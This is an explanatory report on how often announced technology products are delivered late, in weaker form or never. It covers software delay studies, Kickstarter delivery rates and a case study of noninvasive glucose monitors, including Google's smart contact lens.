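# How often announced technologies are delivered, and how far to discount what AI companies announce

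## What counts as an announcement, a delivery and a base rate

Technology companies often announce products before they have finished making them. Marketing researchers call this a new product preannouncement. *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?* (Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan, 2004) gives some of the reasons companies do it: to give customers and partners time to prepare, inform the stock market, advertise the firm as a leader in its field and keep customers from moving to a competitor. Some of these products arrive on time, others arrive late or do less than the company described, and some never arrive. Since the early 1980s, the computer trade has used the word vaporware for products that the public has heard about but that ship very late or never. A customer, investor or government can use the record of earlier announcements to decide how far to believe a new one,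 but only with rules for judging what each company announced and whether it delivered.

Google's glucose-sensing contact lens is a case where the rules matter. In January 2014, Otis and Parviz wrote in *Introducing our smart contact lens project* that Google was testing prototypes that could measure the glucose in a wearer's tears once a second, as a possible aid to people with diabetes. They said the work was in its early days and gave no date. Novartis, a drugmaker, then licensed the technology, and its chief executive, Joe Jimenez, hoped to have a product ready within about five years (Healthcare Digital, *Novartis, Google Develop 'Smart' Lens; Hope to Commercialize in Five Years*). In November 2018, Verily, the Google sister company that had taken over the project, put it on hold (Reuters, *Alphabet unit halts glucose-detecting contact lens project*, 2018).

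Nobody could ever buy the lens, so in one sense it was never delivered. But Google had not promised to sell one by any date, and its statement that it was testing prototypes was true. The five-year hope came from a partner. "On hold" is neither a delivery nor a cancellation, and Verily closed its medical device programme only in August 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Alphabet’s Verily shutters medical device unit*.

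### What a company has announced

An announcement is a public statement by a company that a product, capability or practice exists or will exist, with or without a date. This definition is broader than "preannouncement" in the marketing literature because it includes claims about the present. A capability claim is an announcement about what a system can or will be able to do, such as "our program will translate contracts without errors by next summer". A safety commitment is an announcement about how a company will test, secure, limit or report on its systems, such as "we will publish our test results before every release".

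One press release often contains several announcements, which a scorer has to separate before grading them. For each one, the scorer notes the exact words, the speaker, the date and the deadline. The words matter because a speaker who expresses a hope commits to less than one who makes a promise. Interim deadlines count as well. Jimenez had said that human tests of a companion lens that would focus automatically were on track to begin in 2016, but Fortune (2016) reported that Novartis had abandoned that goal. A scorer could therefore record a missed date well before the five years were up. Announcements without a deadline are harder to score because they can never be late. To include them, a scorer has to choose a cut-off in advance, say ten years, and apply it to all of them.

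A company may claim that a capability exists, that people can use it or that it has the promised effect. These are separate claims, but news coverage tends to run them together. For example, a company might announce software that spots broken bones on X-rays and so shortens waits in emergency departments. The software may match radiologists on stored images before any hospital can buy it. Hospitals may then buy it and find that waits are as long as before, because patients were waiting for a bed and not for a diagnosis. Testing the software on new images would settle whether it has the capability, trying to order it would settle whether it is available, and comparing waiting times with and without it would show its effect. In each case the best evidence is an independent check, meaning a test by people or methods the company does not control.

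The contact lens had part of the capability it needed. According to Verily's *Update on our Smart Lens program with Alcon*, the company had fitted sensors and wireless electronics into lenses, built thousands of them in various designs and taken readings from people's eyes. But people with diabetes needed a tear reading that followed blood glucose closely enough for medical use, and Verily's clinical work did not find one. Other groups have since made progress on capability but not on availability. They have reported correlations between tear and blood glucose as high as 0.96 in animals, but only one of the studies in the review *Contemporary Research Questions in the Field of Contact Lenses* included any human testing.

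### Six delivery grades

Each announcement has one of six outcomes, called delivery grades. The table applies the grades to an invented example in which a company says in January 2020 that a pocket device translating speech in forty languages will be on sale by January 2022.

| Delivery grade | When it applies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| As stated | The product arrives by the deadline and does what the company described | The device goes on sale in December 2021 with forty languages |
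| Late | The product does what the company described but arrives after the deadline | The device goes on sale in January 2025 with forty languages |
| In weaker form | The product arrives but does less than the company described | The device goes on sale in January 2022 with six languages |
| Withdrawn after launch | The product arrives and the company soon takes it back | The device goes on sale in January 2022, and the company recalls it that autumn |
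| Never delivered | The deadline has passed and nothing has arrived | The company closes in 2023 with no device on sale |
| Not yet due | The deadline lies ahead | In June 2021 the engineers are still at work |

A product that is both late and weaker than the company described fits two grades. The scorer grades it "in weaker form" and records the delay as a separate number. The withdrawal grade also needs a limit, because every product eventually leaves the market. Operators are now switching off 3G mobile networks after about two decades of service, for example, and few people would call that a broken promise.

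A grade also holds only as of the day of scoring, as does the label "vaporware". ITPro's *What is vaporware?* points out that missing a launch date is not enough to earn a product the label, and that the product loses it on arrival. Critics called 3G vaporware throughout the 1990s, before it came into use early in the next decade. Duke Nukem Forever, a video game announced in 1997, was a standard example until it came out in 2011. A scorer would have been right to mark the game "never delivered" in 2010 and "late" in 2012. Google's lens, measured against Jimenez's hope of five years, has been "never delivered" since 2019. The narrower statement that Google was testing prototypes gets "as stated".

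### Measuring lateness

"Late" covers a week and a decade alike, so a scorer needs a number as well. The slip ratio is the actual time from announcement to delivery, divided by the time promised:

slip ratio = actual time ÷ promised time

The late translator in the table was promised in two years but took five, from January 2020 to January 2025, so its slip ratio is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. A product that arrives on time has a ratio of 1, and an early one has a ratio below 1.

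Wu and colleagues define delay from the same two durations by subtracting the promised time from the actual time, which gives the translator a delay of three years. A product promised in ten years that takes thirteen is also three years late, but its slip ratio is only 1.3, and a forecaster would reasonably trust that company's dates more. The ratio exaggerates delays on very short promises. For example, software promised in one month that takes three has a ratio of 3 but is only two months late. The ratio also depends on which announcement the count starts from. If the translator company had announced in January 2022 that it needed one more year, the ratio for that second promise would be 3 ÷ 1 = 3. Counting from the first announcement stops a company from improving its record by issuing new dates.

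The slip ratio is undefined for a product that never arrives, because there is no actual delivery time to divide by the promised time. While the company is still working on the product, the scorer can state a minimum. Six years after a two-year promise, for example, the ratio will be at least 3 if the product ever ships. Once the company gives up, the minimum is no longer meaningful. An average slip ratio therefore describes only the products that arrived. If companies promise ten products in two years each, and six arrive after three years and four never arrive, the average ratio is 1.5, which leaves out the four failures. The scorer therefore has to report the share of products delivered alongside the average.

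A delivery rate should leave out announcements that are not yet due, because they may still succeed. Suppose that of twenty announcements, eight have led to products, four have passed their deadlines without producing one, and eight have deadlines in the future. Counting the pending eight as failures gives a delivery rate of 8 in 20, or 40%. Leaving them out gives 8 in 12, or 67%. The second calculation is right, as long as the scorer decides which announcements to count by their deadlines and not by their outcomes. A product that comes out two years early should stay out of the count until its deadline passes. Otherwise, early successes are counted years before failures from the same group can be.

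### From a list to a base rate

A reference class is a set of past cases of a given kind, and a base rate is the share of them that had a given outcome. The outcome has to be specified because, in the same set of announcements, the share delivered as stated can be far lower than the share delivered at all.

Choosing the reference class is harder, and philosophers have long discussed the problem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, Alan Hájek uses his own chance of living to 80 as an example. He is a male, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the share of people who reach 80 presumably differs among those classes. If probability is just the frequency within a class, he has no single probability of reaching 80. A forecaster assessing Google's lens in 2014 had the same problem. The lens was a medical device, a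 piece of miniature electronics, a Google research project and an attempt to measure glucose without drawing blood, and each of these classes has its own track record.

The cases in a narrow class resemble the new case more closely, but there are fewer of them. With four past cases, a base rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and with one it can only be 0 or 100%. Hájek holds that frequencies in finite classes are evidence about a probability but not conclusive, since a fair coin can land heads in nine of ten tosses.

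An incomplete list of cases makes the base rate wrong, even if the reference class is well chosen. The denominator is the number of all announcements in the class, including forgotten ones. In the 1980s, according to ITPro, technology magazines printed annual lists of products so late that they counted as vaporware. A list of twenty such products would not show how common long delays were, because it omits the total number of products announced. If companies announced forty in that period, half were badly overdue, but if they announced two thousand, 1% were. Relying on memory causes the same problem, because people retell stories of famous failures but not of products that went on sale on time.

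Studies of products that reached the market err in the other direction. Jerker Denrell described the general problem in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). People learn from the organisations that survived and see too few of the many that failed, so they can form false beliefs about what good management is. Similarly, if companies announce 100 products and ship 60, 30 of them on time, a study of shipped products will find that half were on time, although only 30% of the announced products were.

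Repeated announcements also make delivery rates harder to interpret. A company might say every January for five years that its household robot will be on sale within twelve months, and still have no robot at the end. Its five failed announcements are not independent pieces of evidence, because whatever held the robot up in the first year probably held it up in the others. If five other companies each made one announcement and kept it, the delivery rate is 5 in 10 by announcement and 5 in 6 by company, so a forecaster has to know which of the two a source is reporting. Different companies' announcements can also depend on one another. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which about a quarter of preannouncements were responses to a competitor's announcement or launch.

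### Calibration and the discount

Base rates are useful to forecasters because they can be turned into probabilities, which can then be scored. The usual test is calibration. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines a forecaster as calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of statements that come true equals the probability assigned to them. Of all the claims given 80%, for example, 80% should come true. If only 70% do, the forecaster is overconfident, and if 95% do, underconfident. A single miss doesn't show poor calibration, because claims given 70% should fail three times in ten. The research the paper reviewed found overconfidence in most tasks, but weather forecasters, who usually had years of practice in stating probabilities, were quite well calibrated.

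Companies seldom attach a probability to an announcement, but a flat statement that a product will be on sale next year implies that this is almost certain. The discount is the probability an announcement implies minus the probability a forecaster gives it. If the wording implies 95% and comparable announcements have come true 60% of the time, a forecaster who follows the base rate applies a discount of 35 percentage points. The discount can be negative when a company speaks cautiously about the kind of product that is usually delivered.

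Applying the same discount to every announcement makes poor use of the record, even when the average is right. If 60% of announcements in a field come true, a forecaster who gives each one a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which are more likely to be delivered. The meteorologist Allan Murphy treated the ability to make that distinction as a separate component of a forecaster's score, which he called resolution. A forecaster can gain resolution only by finding kinds of announcement with different delivery rates.

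## How often announced software and hardware ships late

Companies that make software, computer hardware and telecommunications equipment announce products in advance more often than companies in most industries. One of the main counts of how late those products are is *Truth or Consequences* (2001), by Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao. They compared the promised and actual release dates of 123 software products that companies had announced before release between 1985 and 1995. The average delay was 3.5 months, with 47% of the products more than three months late and only six early.

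Bayus and colleagues took their products from a list in a trade newsletter, and Wu and colleagues, who cite the study, call them "key" products. The sample therefore leans towards releases that people in the trade were waiting for, and isn't a random sample of everything software companies announced in those years. If the newsletter's editors paid more attention to a product once it was late, the list also overstates how common delays were.

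The length of a delay was almost uncorrelated with how far ahead the company had announced the product (correlation 0.02). For software like this, adding a few months to the announced date therefore works better than multiplying the promised wait by an average slip ratio. This may not hold for technologies that companies promise many years ahead.

### Which products were late

Wu and colleagues wrote to 1,252 managers, mostly heads of marketing, in business units with at least 250 employees, and asked about delays to the product each unit had most recently announced in advance. Of the 201 who replied, 82 had made no such announcement in the previous two years and six left out necessary answers, so the results cover 113 products. Eighty of these (71%) were late, by 9.3 weeks on average and a year at most.

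The average delay across all 113 products, including those that shipped on time, was about 6.6 weeks, less than half the roughly 15 weeks that Bayus and colleagues found. The method may explain part of the gap. Managers were reporting on their own business units, and only 16.4% of those surveyed responded. The two-year window also tends to leave out long delays, because unfinished products had no final delay to report.

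The survey is more useful for comparing late products with punctual ones. Delays were longer when the company had made its announcement to answer or head off a competitor, when the product was more innovative, and when it threatened sales of the company's existing products. The last result surprised Wu and colleagues, who had expected such companies to hurry because customers stop buying the current model when they know a better one is coming. Osborne Computer filed for bankruptcy after announcing its next machine too early and losing sales of its existing ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that managers become more reluctant to replace a profitable product as the launch date approaches. IBM, for example, developed a faster processor design, known as reduced instruction set computing, but put off using it and lost ground to other computer makers.

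Products shipped closer to their announced dates at companies whose departments coordinated well and at companies whose senior managers insisted on meeting those dates. The link with coordination was the strongest result in the survey. Monarch Computer was an example of poor coordination. It promised textile customers a new knitting machine within six months, and its director of software development complained that nobody had considered how long the machine's software would take to write.

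There is weaker evidence that delays also tended to be shorter at companies that dominated their markets and at companies whose business partners could punish them for lateness. If neither factor made any difference, results this strong would turn up by chance about 8% of the time, above the usual 5% cutoff. In Bayus and colleagues' sample, larger firms were less likely to be three months late or more, which supports the finding on dominance.

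An outsider can't easily see how well a company's departments work together, and a manager whose product was late may remember the coordination as worse than it was. A customer can often see other factors, such as whether an announcement came days after a competitor's launch, how new the technology is and whether the company has a profitable older product to protect.

### Announcing early to keep a rival out

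Some companies may announce dates that they don't intend to meet. An announcement can hurt a competitor before the product exists. When IBM announced a disk-drive system for mainframe computers, sales at EMC, the market leader, stopped growing. Bayus and colleagues modeled how announcing a false date could benefit a company. In their model, a company with fairly low development costs announces an early date, a rival decides not to develop a competing product, and the company ships later than it said.

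In an invented example of the reasoning, a company can finish a product in one year for $18 million or in two years for $8 million. Missing its announced date costs the company $3 million in lost trust. A rival hears the announcement and has to decide whether to develop a competing product without knowing whether the company will meet that date.

| What the company does | What the rival does | Sales ($m) | Development cost ($m) | Lost trust ($m) | Profit ($m) |
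|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces two years and takes two | Enters | 12 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Announces one year and takes one | Stays out | 30 | 18 | 0 | 12 |
| Announces one year and takes two | Stays out | 24 | 8 | 3 | 13 |

The company does best by announcing the early date and missing it, but this bluff works only if the rival believes the announcement. Suppose the rival would lose $4 million by entering against a product that arrives in one year, and would make $6 million against one that takes two. If the rival thinks 70% of companies announcing an early date will meet it, entering has an expected value of 0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × 6 = −1, a loss of $1 million, so it stays out. If it thinks only half will, it expects to gain $1 million and enters. Bluffing therefore depends on most other companies meeting the early dates they announce.

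Honest early dates come from the companies with the lowest costs. A company that could rush the product for $10 million would make $20 million by shipping on time, so it has no reason to bluff. A company that needed $22 million even for the slow version would lose $1 million after a successful bluff (24 − 22 − 3). Companies in between are the most tempted to bluff, because their costs are low enough to make the product worthwhile but too high to make rushing attractive.

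The delays in Bayus and colleagues' sample fit this model because only six of the 123 products arrived early. If companies had announced their honest best guesses and been equally likely to err in either direction, about as many products would have arrived early as late.

But honest companies can produce the same pattern if they plan too optimistically. A 1995 Standish Group survey of 8,000 software projects in the United States, cited by Wu and colleagues, found that 84% missed their schedule, went over budget or lacked some planned features. The survey covered software projects in general, not announcements aimed at rivals. Few products arrive early because a company that finishes ahead of schedule can wait until the announced date, while one that is behind can't ship on time.

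The link between delay and competitive motives doesn't prove that companies were bluffing either, because haste would also produce it. A company rushing to answer a rival may name a date before its engineers have worked out what they are building. The delays that protected existing products look more deliberate, but managers may have believed those dates when they announced them and changed their minds later.

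Wu and colleagues point out that intent is very hard to prove without evidence such as internal e-mails. In court, proof that a company made the announcement in response to a competitor would not be enough to show it. Optimistic planning alone can explain why most products are late, and the counts don't measure how many companies were also bluffing. A customer deciding whether to wait for a product has to allow for the delay either way.

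### What a missed date costs the company

Bluffing is profitable in the example only because lost trust costs the company so little. If missing the date cost $5 million instead of $3 million, the company would make $11 million by bluffing and $12 million by shipping on time, so it would meet the date.

Share prices give a rough idea of what delays cost companies. Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, studied 101 firms that publicly admitted they would miss a promised launch date. They estimated that the firms lost an average of 5.25% of their market value around the day of the news, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars, beyond any change expected without the news. Mitchell (2023), in *Event studies on the market value effects of new product introduction delays*, also found losses among large American companies in the S&P 500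 index between 1999 and 2018. When Boeing delayed its 787 Dreamliner airliner, its suppliers lost value too, and the first delay, in 2007, did more damage than a further one in 2009.

These losses would make bluffing expensive for a large listed company. But they reflect more than lost trust, because a delay also postpones sales and may reveal technical trouble. An unlisted start-up with little reputation has less to lose.

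The falls in share prices also suggest that investors had trusted the announced dates too much, because a delay that everyone expected would have had little effect on prices. Investors may have learned from Boeing's first delay, which would explain why its share price fell less after the later one.

Companies that release products late also tend to become less profitable. *The Effect of Product Introduction Delays on Operating Performance* covers 450 listed firms and reports a median fall of between 2.70% and 3.44% over three years in return on assets, which measures profit relative to what a company owns. Some of that fall may have other causes, since a badly run company is likely to have both late products and poor profits.

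### Products that never arrive

The studies by Bayus and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues measured the time between promised and actual shipping dates. Their samples therefore consist largely of products that came out, and can't show what share of announced products never ship. The Standish survey found that companies had dropped more than 30% of software projects before completion, but they may never have announced some of those projects.

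Crowdfunding sites provide a better list of announced products. On Kickstarter, the largest such site, a team describes a product, gives a delivery date and asks the public for money. Supporters, called backers, pay only if the campaign reaches its funding goal, and most expect the product in return. Each funded campaign is in effect an announcement with a deadline, and its page stays online even if the team fails to deliver. The list still leaves out campaigns that don't reach their funding goal, and about 80% of technology campaigns don't.

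In the largest survey of Kickstarter backers, *Delivery Rates on Kickstarter* (Mollick, 2015) estimated that about 9% of funded projects failed to deliver (range 5% to 14%). Kickstarter helped Mollick gather the data but did not pay him. Of the 456,751 backers he contacted, 47,188 replied, covering 30,323 projects of all kinds, including films, games and music. He counted a reward as a failure if the backer did not expect ever to receive it or had received something other than what the team promised. At least half of the responding backers reported a failure in 8.6% of projects. The figure was 9.95% when one backer's report was enough and 5.6% when all had to agree. Projects averaged only 1.56 replies each, so a single backer often decided the result.

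The more important weakness is that Mollick did not count a project as a failure if the backer had received nothing yet but still expected to. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *9% of Kickstarter projects fail*, another 18.8% of respondents were in this position, and some of their projects were not yet due. If none of them ever received anything, the share of disappointed backers would rise from 7.2% to 26%.

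Two later studies looked only at technology, and their results seem to conflict. In a student research paper, *From the Crowd to the Market*, Dzene (2019) examined 941 funded projects in the United States and found that 92% had delivered and 8% had failed, close to Mollick's figure. Only 35 of the 75 failed projects had officially offered refunds. The average delay among projects that delivered was 55 days in the raw data. Dzene's headline figure is 80 days, calculated after filling in missing values and limiting extreme ones, but those steps should have changed the average by only a few days, so 55 is the safer number.

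Jensen and Özkil (2018), in *Identifying challenges in crowdfunded product development*, found far more undelivered products. They checked a random sample of 114 consumer hardware campaigns, each with a funding goal above $5,000, at least two years after funding ended. The table adds this report's delivery grades to their counts.

| Outcome when checked | Campaigns | Share | Delivery grade |
|---|---|---|---|
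| Delivered less than three months late, or on time | 36 | 32% | As stated or late |
| Delivered three to twelve months late | 28 | 25% | Late |
| Delivered more than a year late | 5 | 4% | Late |
| More than a year late, team still working | 30 | 26% | Never delivered, so far |
| Stalled or abandoned | 15 | 13% | Never delivered |

Of the 114 campaigns, 45 (39%) had delivered nothing. The share that had stalled or been given up was 13%, close to the failure rates that Mollick and Dzene report. Most of the gap between those rates and the 39% comes from the 30 teams that were still working more than a year after their deadlines. Their prospects looked poor, since only five of the 50 campaigns that had gone more than a year past the promised date had delivered by the time of the check. Failure rates are therefore much lower than the share of campaigns that have not delivered.

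Some delivered products belong in the "in weaker form" grade. Backers of 17 of the 69 delivered products complained of missing features, and backers of 15 reported design flaws that interfered with the product's main function. Jensen and Özkil found that late products were significantly more likely to lack something the team had promised, so the extra time did not usually lead to a better product.

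The teams mostly blamed manufacturing. Problems with production quality came up in 32 of the 114 campaigns and trouble obtaining components in 16, while 12 teams struggled to turn a working prototype into something a factory could make. Teams may prefer to blame suppliers rather than themselves, but Miito, an alternative to the electric kettle, shows that a real prototype may still never become a finished product. Its designers had demonstrated working versions and raised €818,098 from 6,052 backers, with the first deliveries due in April 2016. They halted the project in March 2017 after losing their manufacturing partner and facing safety certification problems and rising costs.

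Kickstarter also offers some evidence on whether companies that ship late were bluffing. Most campaigns come from small teams, which have less reason than a dominant software company to scare off a rival, yet they are often late too. Jensen and Özkil cite earlier work by Mollick in which more than 75% of projects missed their delivery dates. In *Preorder Now*, Pullen (2015) reports an investor's count of 91 crowdfunded products that also had venture capital, only 20% of which arrived on time. Teams have a motive to promise early delivery, since it may attract backers, but Mollick judged them "generally honest, if overconfident".

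These failure rates don't apply directly to established companies, which have more money and experience than most Kickstarter teams. Established companies can also abandon a product more quietly, because they often haven't taken anyone's money for it. When Airbus announced a 555-seat airliner, Boeing responded with plans for a longer 747. It then dropped those plans in favour of a smaller, faster aircraft, the Sonic Cruiser, and by 2004 it had put that on hold too.

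## Noninvasive glucose monitoring

Most of the late products in the software and hardware studies relied on technology that already worked, but companies have announced noninvasive glucose monitors without knowing whether the measurement was possible. People with diabetes need to track their blood glucose (sugar), and many prick a finger several times a day to do it. A noninvasive monitor would measure it without piercing the skin, and inventors have tried using light, radio waves, breath, saliva and tears.

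In *The Pursuit of Noninvasive Glucose* (2017), John L. Smith wrote that well over a hundred approaches had failed and that nobody had yet developed a successful device. He worked on many of these projects, as an employee or as a consultant to inventors and investors. He admits that the failures, some of them his own, have left him biased.

### Why the measurement is hard

To use a finger-prick meter, a person puts a drop of blood on a test strip. The strip contains an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction, which makes the glucose react and release electrons. The meter measures the resulting current, which is proportional to the amount of glucose. *The Progress of Glucose Monitoring* (Villena Gonzales, Mobashsher and Abbosh, 2019) explains that the usual enzyme, glucose oxidase, is specific to glucose, so the rest of the blood hardly affects the result. Some strips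 use an enzyme that also reacts with other sugars, and they are less accurate.

Continuous glucose monitors use the same chemistry on a small sensor under the skin, in the fluid between cells. They take a reading every few minutes, but glucose in that fluid lags 6 to 12 minutes behind glucose in the blood. These monitors pierce the skin, so they are invasive.

Most noninvasive devices have no chemical reaction that picks out glucose. A near-infrared device shines light just beyond the visible red into the skin and measures how much comes back at each wavelength. Glucose absorbs some of this light, but water, fat and protein are far more abundant and absorb it at overlapping wavelengths. At a typical level of 100 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl), a litre of blood contains one gram of glucose, about a thousandth of its weight. Smith puts the minimum acceptable accuracy at about 20 mg/dl either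 way, so the device has to detect a change of about one part in 5,000 of the blood's weight. Differences in skin, changes in temperature and small movements of the sensor can all alter the returning light more than such a change in glucose does.

Water in the body also makes near-infrared readings unreliable. When glucose rises, the body moves water between the blood, the cells and the fluid around them. According to Smith, developers learned at great expense that most of their near-infrared signal came from these shifts. The signal follows glucose for a while, but exercise, drinking, food and the menstrual cycle also move water, and the signal often stops following glucose within 24 hours.

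Raman sensing also uses light, but it records the tiny share that molecules scatter back at a different wavelength. Each kind of molecule produces its own pattern of wavelength changes, so a Raman signal is easier to attribute to glucose. But the signal is very weak, and the skin's fluorescence can mask it.

### Two ways to score accuracy

The usual measure of a glucose monitor's accuracy is the mean absolute relative difference (MARD). For each reading, the tester takes the gap between the device and a laboratory measurement, ignores whether the device was too high or too low, and divides by the laboratory value. MARD is the average of the results. Here it is for three invented readings:

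| Laboratory value (mg/dl) | Device reading (mg/dl) | Gap (mg/dl) | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 78 | 18 | 30% |
| 150 | 144 | 6 | 4% |
| 200 | 210 | 10 | 5% |

The MARD is (30 + 4 + 5) ÷ 3 = 13%. Smith estimates that finger-prick meters have a MARD of 5% to 10% and would consider 15% very good for a noninvasive device. The average looks good by that standard, but a person who relied on the first reading could be harmed. The true level of 60 mg/dl is low enough to need treatment, since low glucose can lead to confusion and unconsciousness, but a person who sees 78 has no reason to eat anything.

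The Clarke error grid, which W. L. Clarke and colleagues published in 1987, takes the consequences of an error into account. It plots each device reading against the laboratory value and divides the plot into five zones:

| Zone | What the reading would lead to |
|---|---|
| A | Correct treatment, because the reading is within 20% of the laboratory value or both are low |
| B | No harm, despite a larger error |
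| C | Unnecessary treatment |
| D | No treatment for a dangerously high or low level |
| E | The opposite of the right treatment |

The invented reading of 78 falls in zone D, and the other two fall in zone A. Smith says the goal for an ordinary meter is 98% of readings in zones A and B and fewer than one in a thousand in zone E.

Both scores can make a bad device look accurate if glucose levels hardly change during the trial. A box with no sensor that always displays 110 would have a MARD of 11% for a wearer whose true levels were 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130, with four readings in zone A and one in zone B. Smith gives a less extreme example, in which more than 97% of readings fell in zones A and B although the MARD was 20%. He judged that device unlikely to be acceptable for home use. Villena Gonzales and colleagues warn against comparing MARD figures from different trials, because the result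 depends heavily on how each trial was run.

### How a useless sensor can look accurate

Inventors often try out a new sensor with an oral glucose tolerance test, which doctors use to diagnose diabetes. A volunteer drinks 50 to 100 grams of glucose, and the inventor compares the sensor's readings with a blood meter's over the next few hours. Blood glucose rises smoothly and then falls, so a sensor that responds to anything else that rises and falls over the same hours will seem to track glucose.

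In this invented example, the "glucose sensor" is a wrist thermometer. The skin warms under the strap, then cools as the room cools.

| Minutes after the drink | Blood glucose (mg/dl) | Skin temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 31.0 |
| 30 | 140 | 31.5 |
| 60 | 170 | 31.9 |
| 90 | 150 | 31.8 |
| 120 | 120 | 31.5 |
| 150 | 100 | 31.2 |

The correlation is 0.97, and its square, a common measure of how well two sets of readings agree, is 0.94. Smith considers a squared correlation of 0.9 good enough to bring a noninvasive device to market. If the inventor fits a straight line to these six points, the device will add 86 mg/dl to its glucose reading for each degree of skin temperature. If a warm room raises the skin temperature by half a degree the next day, the reading will rise by 43 mg/dl even in someone who has eaten nothing.

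In a real test, other changes in the body can also produce the match, because a large dose of sugar disrupts the whole metabolism. Smith lists body temperature, skin moisture, breathing and saliva production among the things that follow the glucose curve. He calls this the "First Law" of noninvasive glucose, and says ignorance of it has misdirected hundreds of millions of dollars of investment.

Arnold, Burmeister and Small (1998) showed in *Phantom Glucose Calibration Models from Simulated Noninvasive Human Near-Infrared Spectra* that a device can seem to measure glucose when there is none. They made glucose-free laboratory samples whose near-infrared readings imitated those of human tissue. They then assigned a made-up glucose value to each reading and looked for a formula that would predict those values, using partial least squares regression, which searches many wavelengths at once for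 the combination that best follows a target.

The formulas failed, as they should have, when Arnold and colleagues assigned the made-up values at random, but they appeared to work when the values followed a pattern over time. Their errors were then essentially the same size as those other researchers had published as evidence that they could measure glucose. Some uncontrolled condition in the experiment had drifted in a way that happened to match the made-up values.

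Errors of that size aren't evidence that a device works, because samples that contained no glucose gave them too. The experiment doesn't prove, however, that the other researchers' devices failed to detect glucose. A more convincing trial would vary glucose in an irregular pattern and check the device's predictions on later days.

Smith recommends cheaper tests before anyone tries a light-based device on people. The device should measure 1 mg/dl of glucose in pure water and 5 mg/dl in a cloudy liquid, and tell glucose from a similar substance such as fructose. The developer should also check every promising correlation against the temperature and humidity of the room.

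Encouraging trial results have not reliably led to products. HospiMedica's *Spectroscopy Used to Measure Glucose Levels* (2001) reported preliminary results in which a monitor that shone near-infrared light onto the forearm gave accurate readings for at least eight weeks. Eight weeks is long enough to rule out the simplest kind of drift, but sixteen years later Smith still knew of no successful device.

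### What companies announced and what arrived

The table shows grades for nine announcements. The older cases come mainly from Smith, and the recent Chinese ones come from 林 (2026), *国内首个“无创+连续监测”血糖仪正式获批，糖友距离告别“扎针”精准测血糖还要多久？*, a report in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. An announcement with no deadline counts as "never delivered" if the company dropped the product or had nothing to show after ten years.

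| Product | Announcement | Outcome | Delivery grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucoview (Sentek) | In 2001, a glucose-sensing contact lens in development | No working prototype by 2017 | Never delivered |
| GlucoWatch (Cygnus), minimally invasive | A watch that measures glucose | US approval by 2002; sales stopped in 2007 | Withdrawn after launch |
| HypoMon (Aimedics) | An alarm for low glucose during sleep | Recalled in Australia in 2013 after missing more episodes than its instructions allowed for | Withdrawn after launch |
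| C8 MediSensors | An optical glucose monitor | Launched, but unstable when the wearer moved; company out of business by 2017 | Withdrawn after launch |
| PositiveID | A breath test for glucose | Company ended its glucose work by 2013 | Never delivered |
| Cybiocare | An armband that uses near-infrared light to warn of low glucose | Only an archived website left by 2017 | Never delivered |
| Google and Novartis lens | In 2014, hope of a product within about five years | On hold from 2018 | Never delivered |
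| NeoGlu 01 (Lepu Medical) | In October 2024, Chinese approval for a monitor to supplement finger pricks | Approved for single readings | As stated |
| GluRing (Lepu Medical) | In August 2026, a ring that measures glucose without finger pricks | On sale in China, but needs finger pricks for calibration | In weaker form |

Four of the nine products never reached the market, and three left it. The two that remain come from one company, so one company in eight succeeded. Three of the failures were not quite the product that people with diabetes were waiting for. HypoMon and Cybiocare's armband only gave warnings, and GlucoWatch was minimally invasive because it used a weak electric current to draw fluid through the skin. Without those three, four of six products failed.

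This failure rate is not a base rate for the field, because Smith was documenting failures and 林 mentions GlucoWatch and C8 MediSensors to show how hard these products are to sell. 林 also reports that two other Chinese companies won approval for noninvasive monitors, in August 2019 and April 2024. They charge about 3,000 and over 4,000 yuan, and sales on the main shopping sites have been modest. But the table also omits most of Smith's hundred-odd failures, including companies that disappeared after a single press release. Four Chinese approvals against more than a hundred failures would give a success rate below 4%, but companies didn't announce every approach that inventors tried, and other products may have been approved.

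A forecaster could have found good reasons in 2014 to doubt Google's lens. Smith cites a 1980 study that found no significant correlation between glucose in tears and in blood. A 2007 study found a correlation of 0.50, which means that tear glucose accounted for only a quarter of the variation in blood glucose. Novartis's chief executive also hoped for a five-year timeline, which was close to the best case. Smith estimates that a company with a finished prototype needs one to three years for a first clinical test, one to three for the main trials and two for regulatory clearance, or four to eight years in all.

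Apple and Samsung aren't in the table because most public information about their glucose projects comes from press reports. *Samsung Galaxy Watch Blood Sugar Tracking* (Gonzales, 2026) still described the feature as a rumour in June 2026. If a journalist predicts glucose readings on next year's watch and they don't appear, the company hasn't broken a promise, so counting such predictions would make both companies' delivery records look worse than they are.

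### Why failed approaches come back

The table lists a glucose-sensing contact lens twice, thirteen years apart. In late 2016, while Google's partners were running late, researchers at the University of Houston and Oregon State University each announced work on another such lens. Smith describes the same repetition across the field and blames it partly on secrecy. Companies rarely publicise their failures, so the next inventor may not know that someone has already tried the idea. A new team may also describe an old technique in different words, and investors then take it for a new one.

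Venture capital firms, which fund most of these companies, assess the market, the people and the technology. The market is easy to assess, and Smith valued blood glucose monitoring at over $10 billion worldwide in 2017. The technology is harder for investors to judge, and the consultants they hire usually know lasers or electronics but not how glucose behaves in tissue. Investors therefore rely heavily on the managers' reputations. When Smith joined a company called Fovioptics in 2004, it was struggling to raise money. It then raised about $4 million, partly because of his involvement. After hiring two executives from a successful maker of glucose meters, it raised $18 million in its next round.

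Some founders also have personal reasons to believe in a weak result. One founder of C8 MediSensors was trying to help his son, who had diabetes, and Smith describes several companies with similar origins. He thinks most people who persist are sincere, though he came across some dishonesty.

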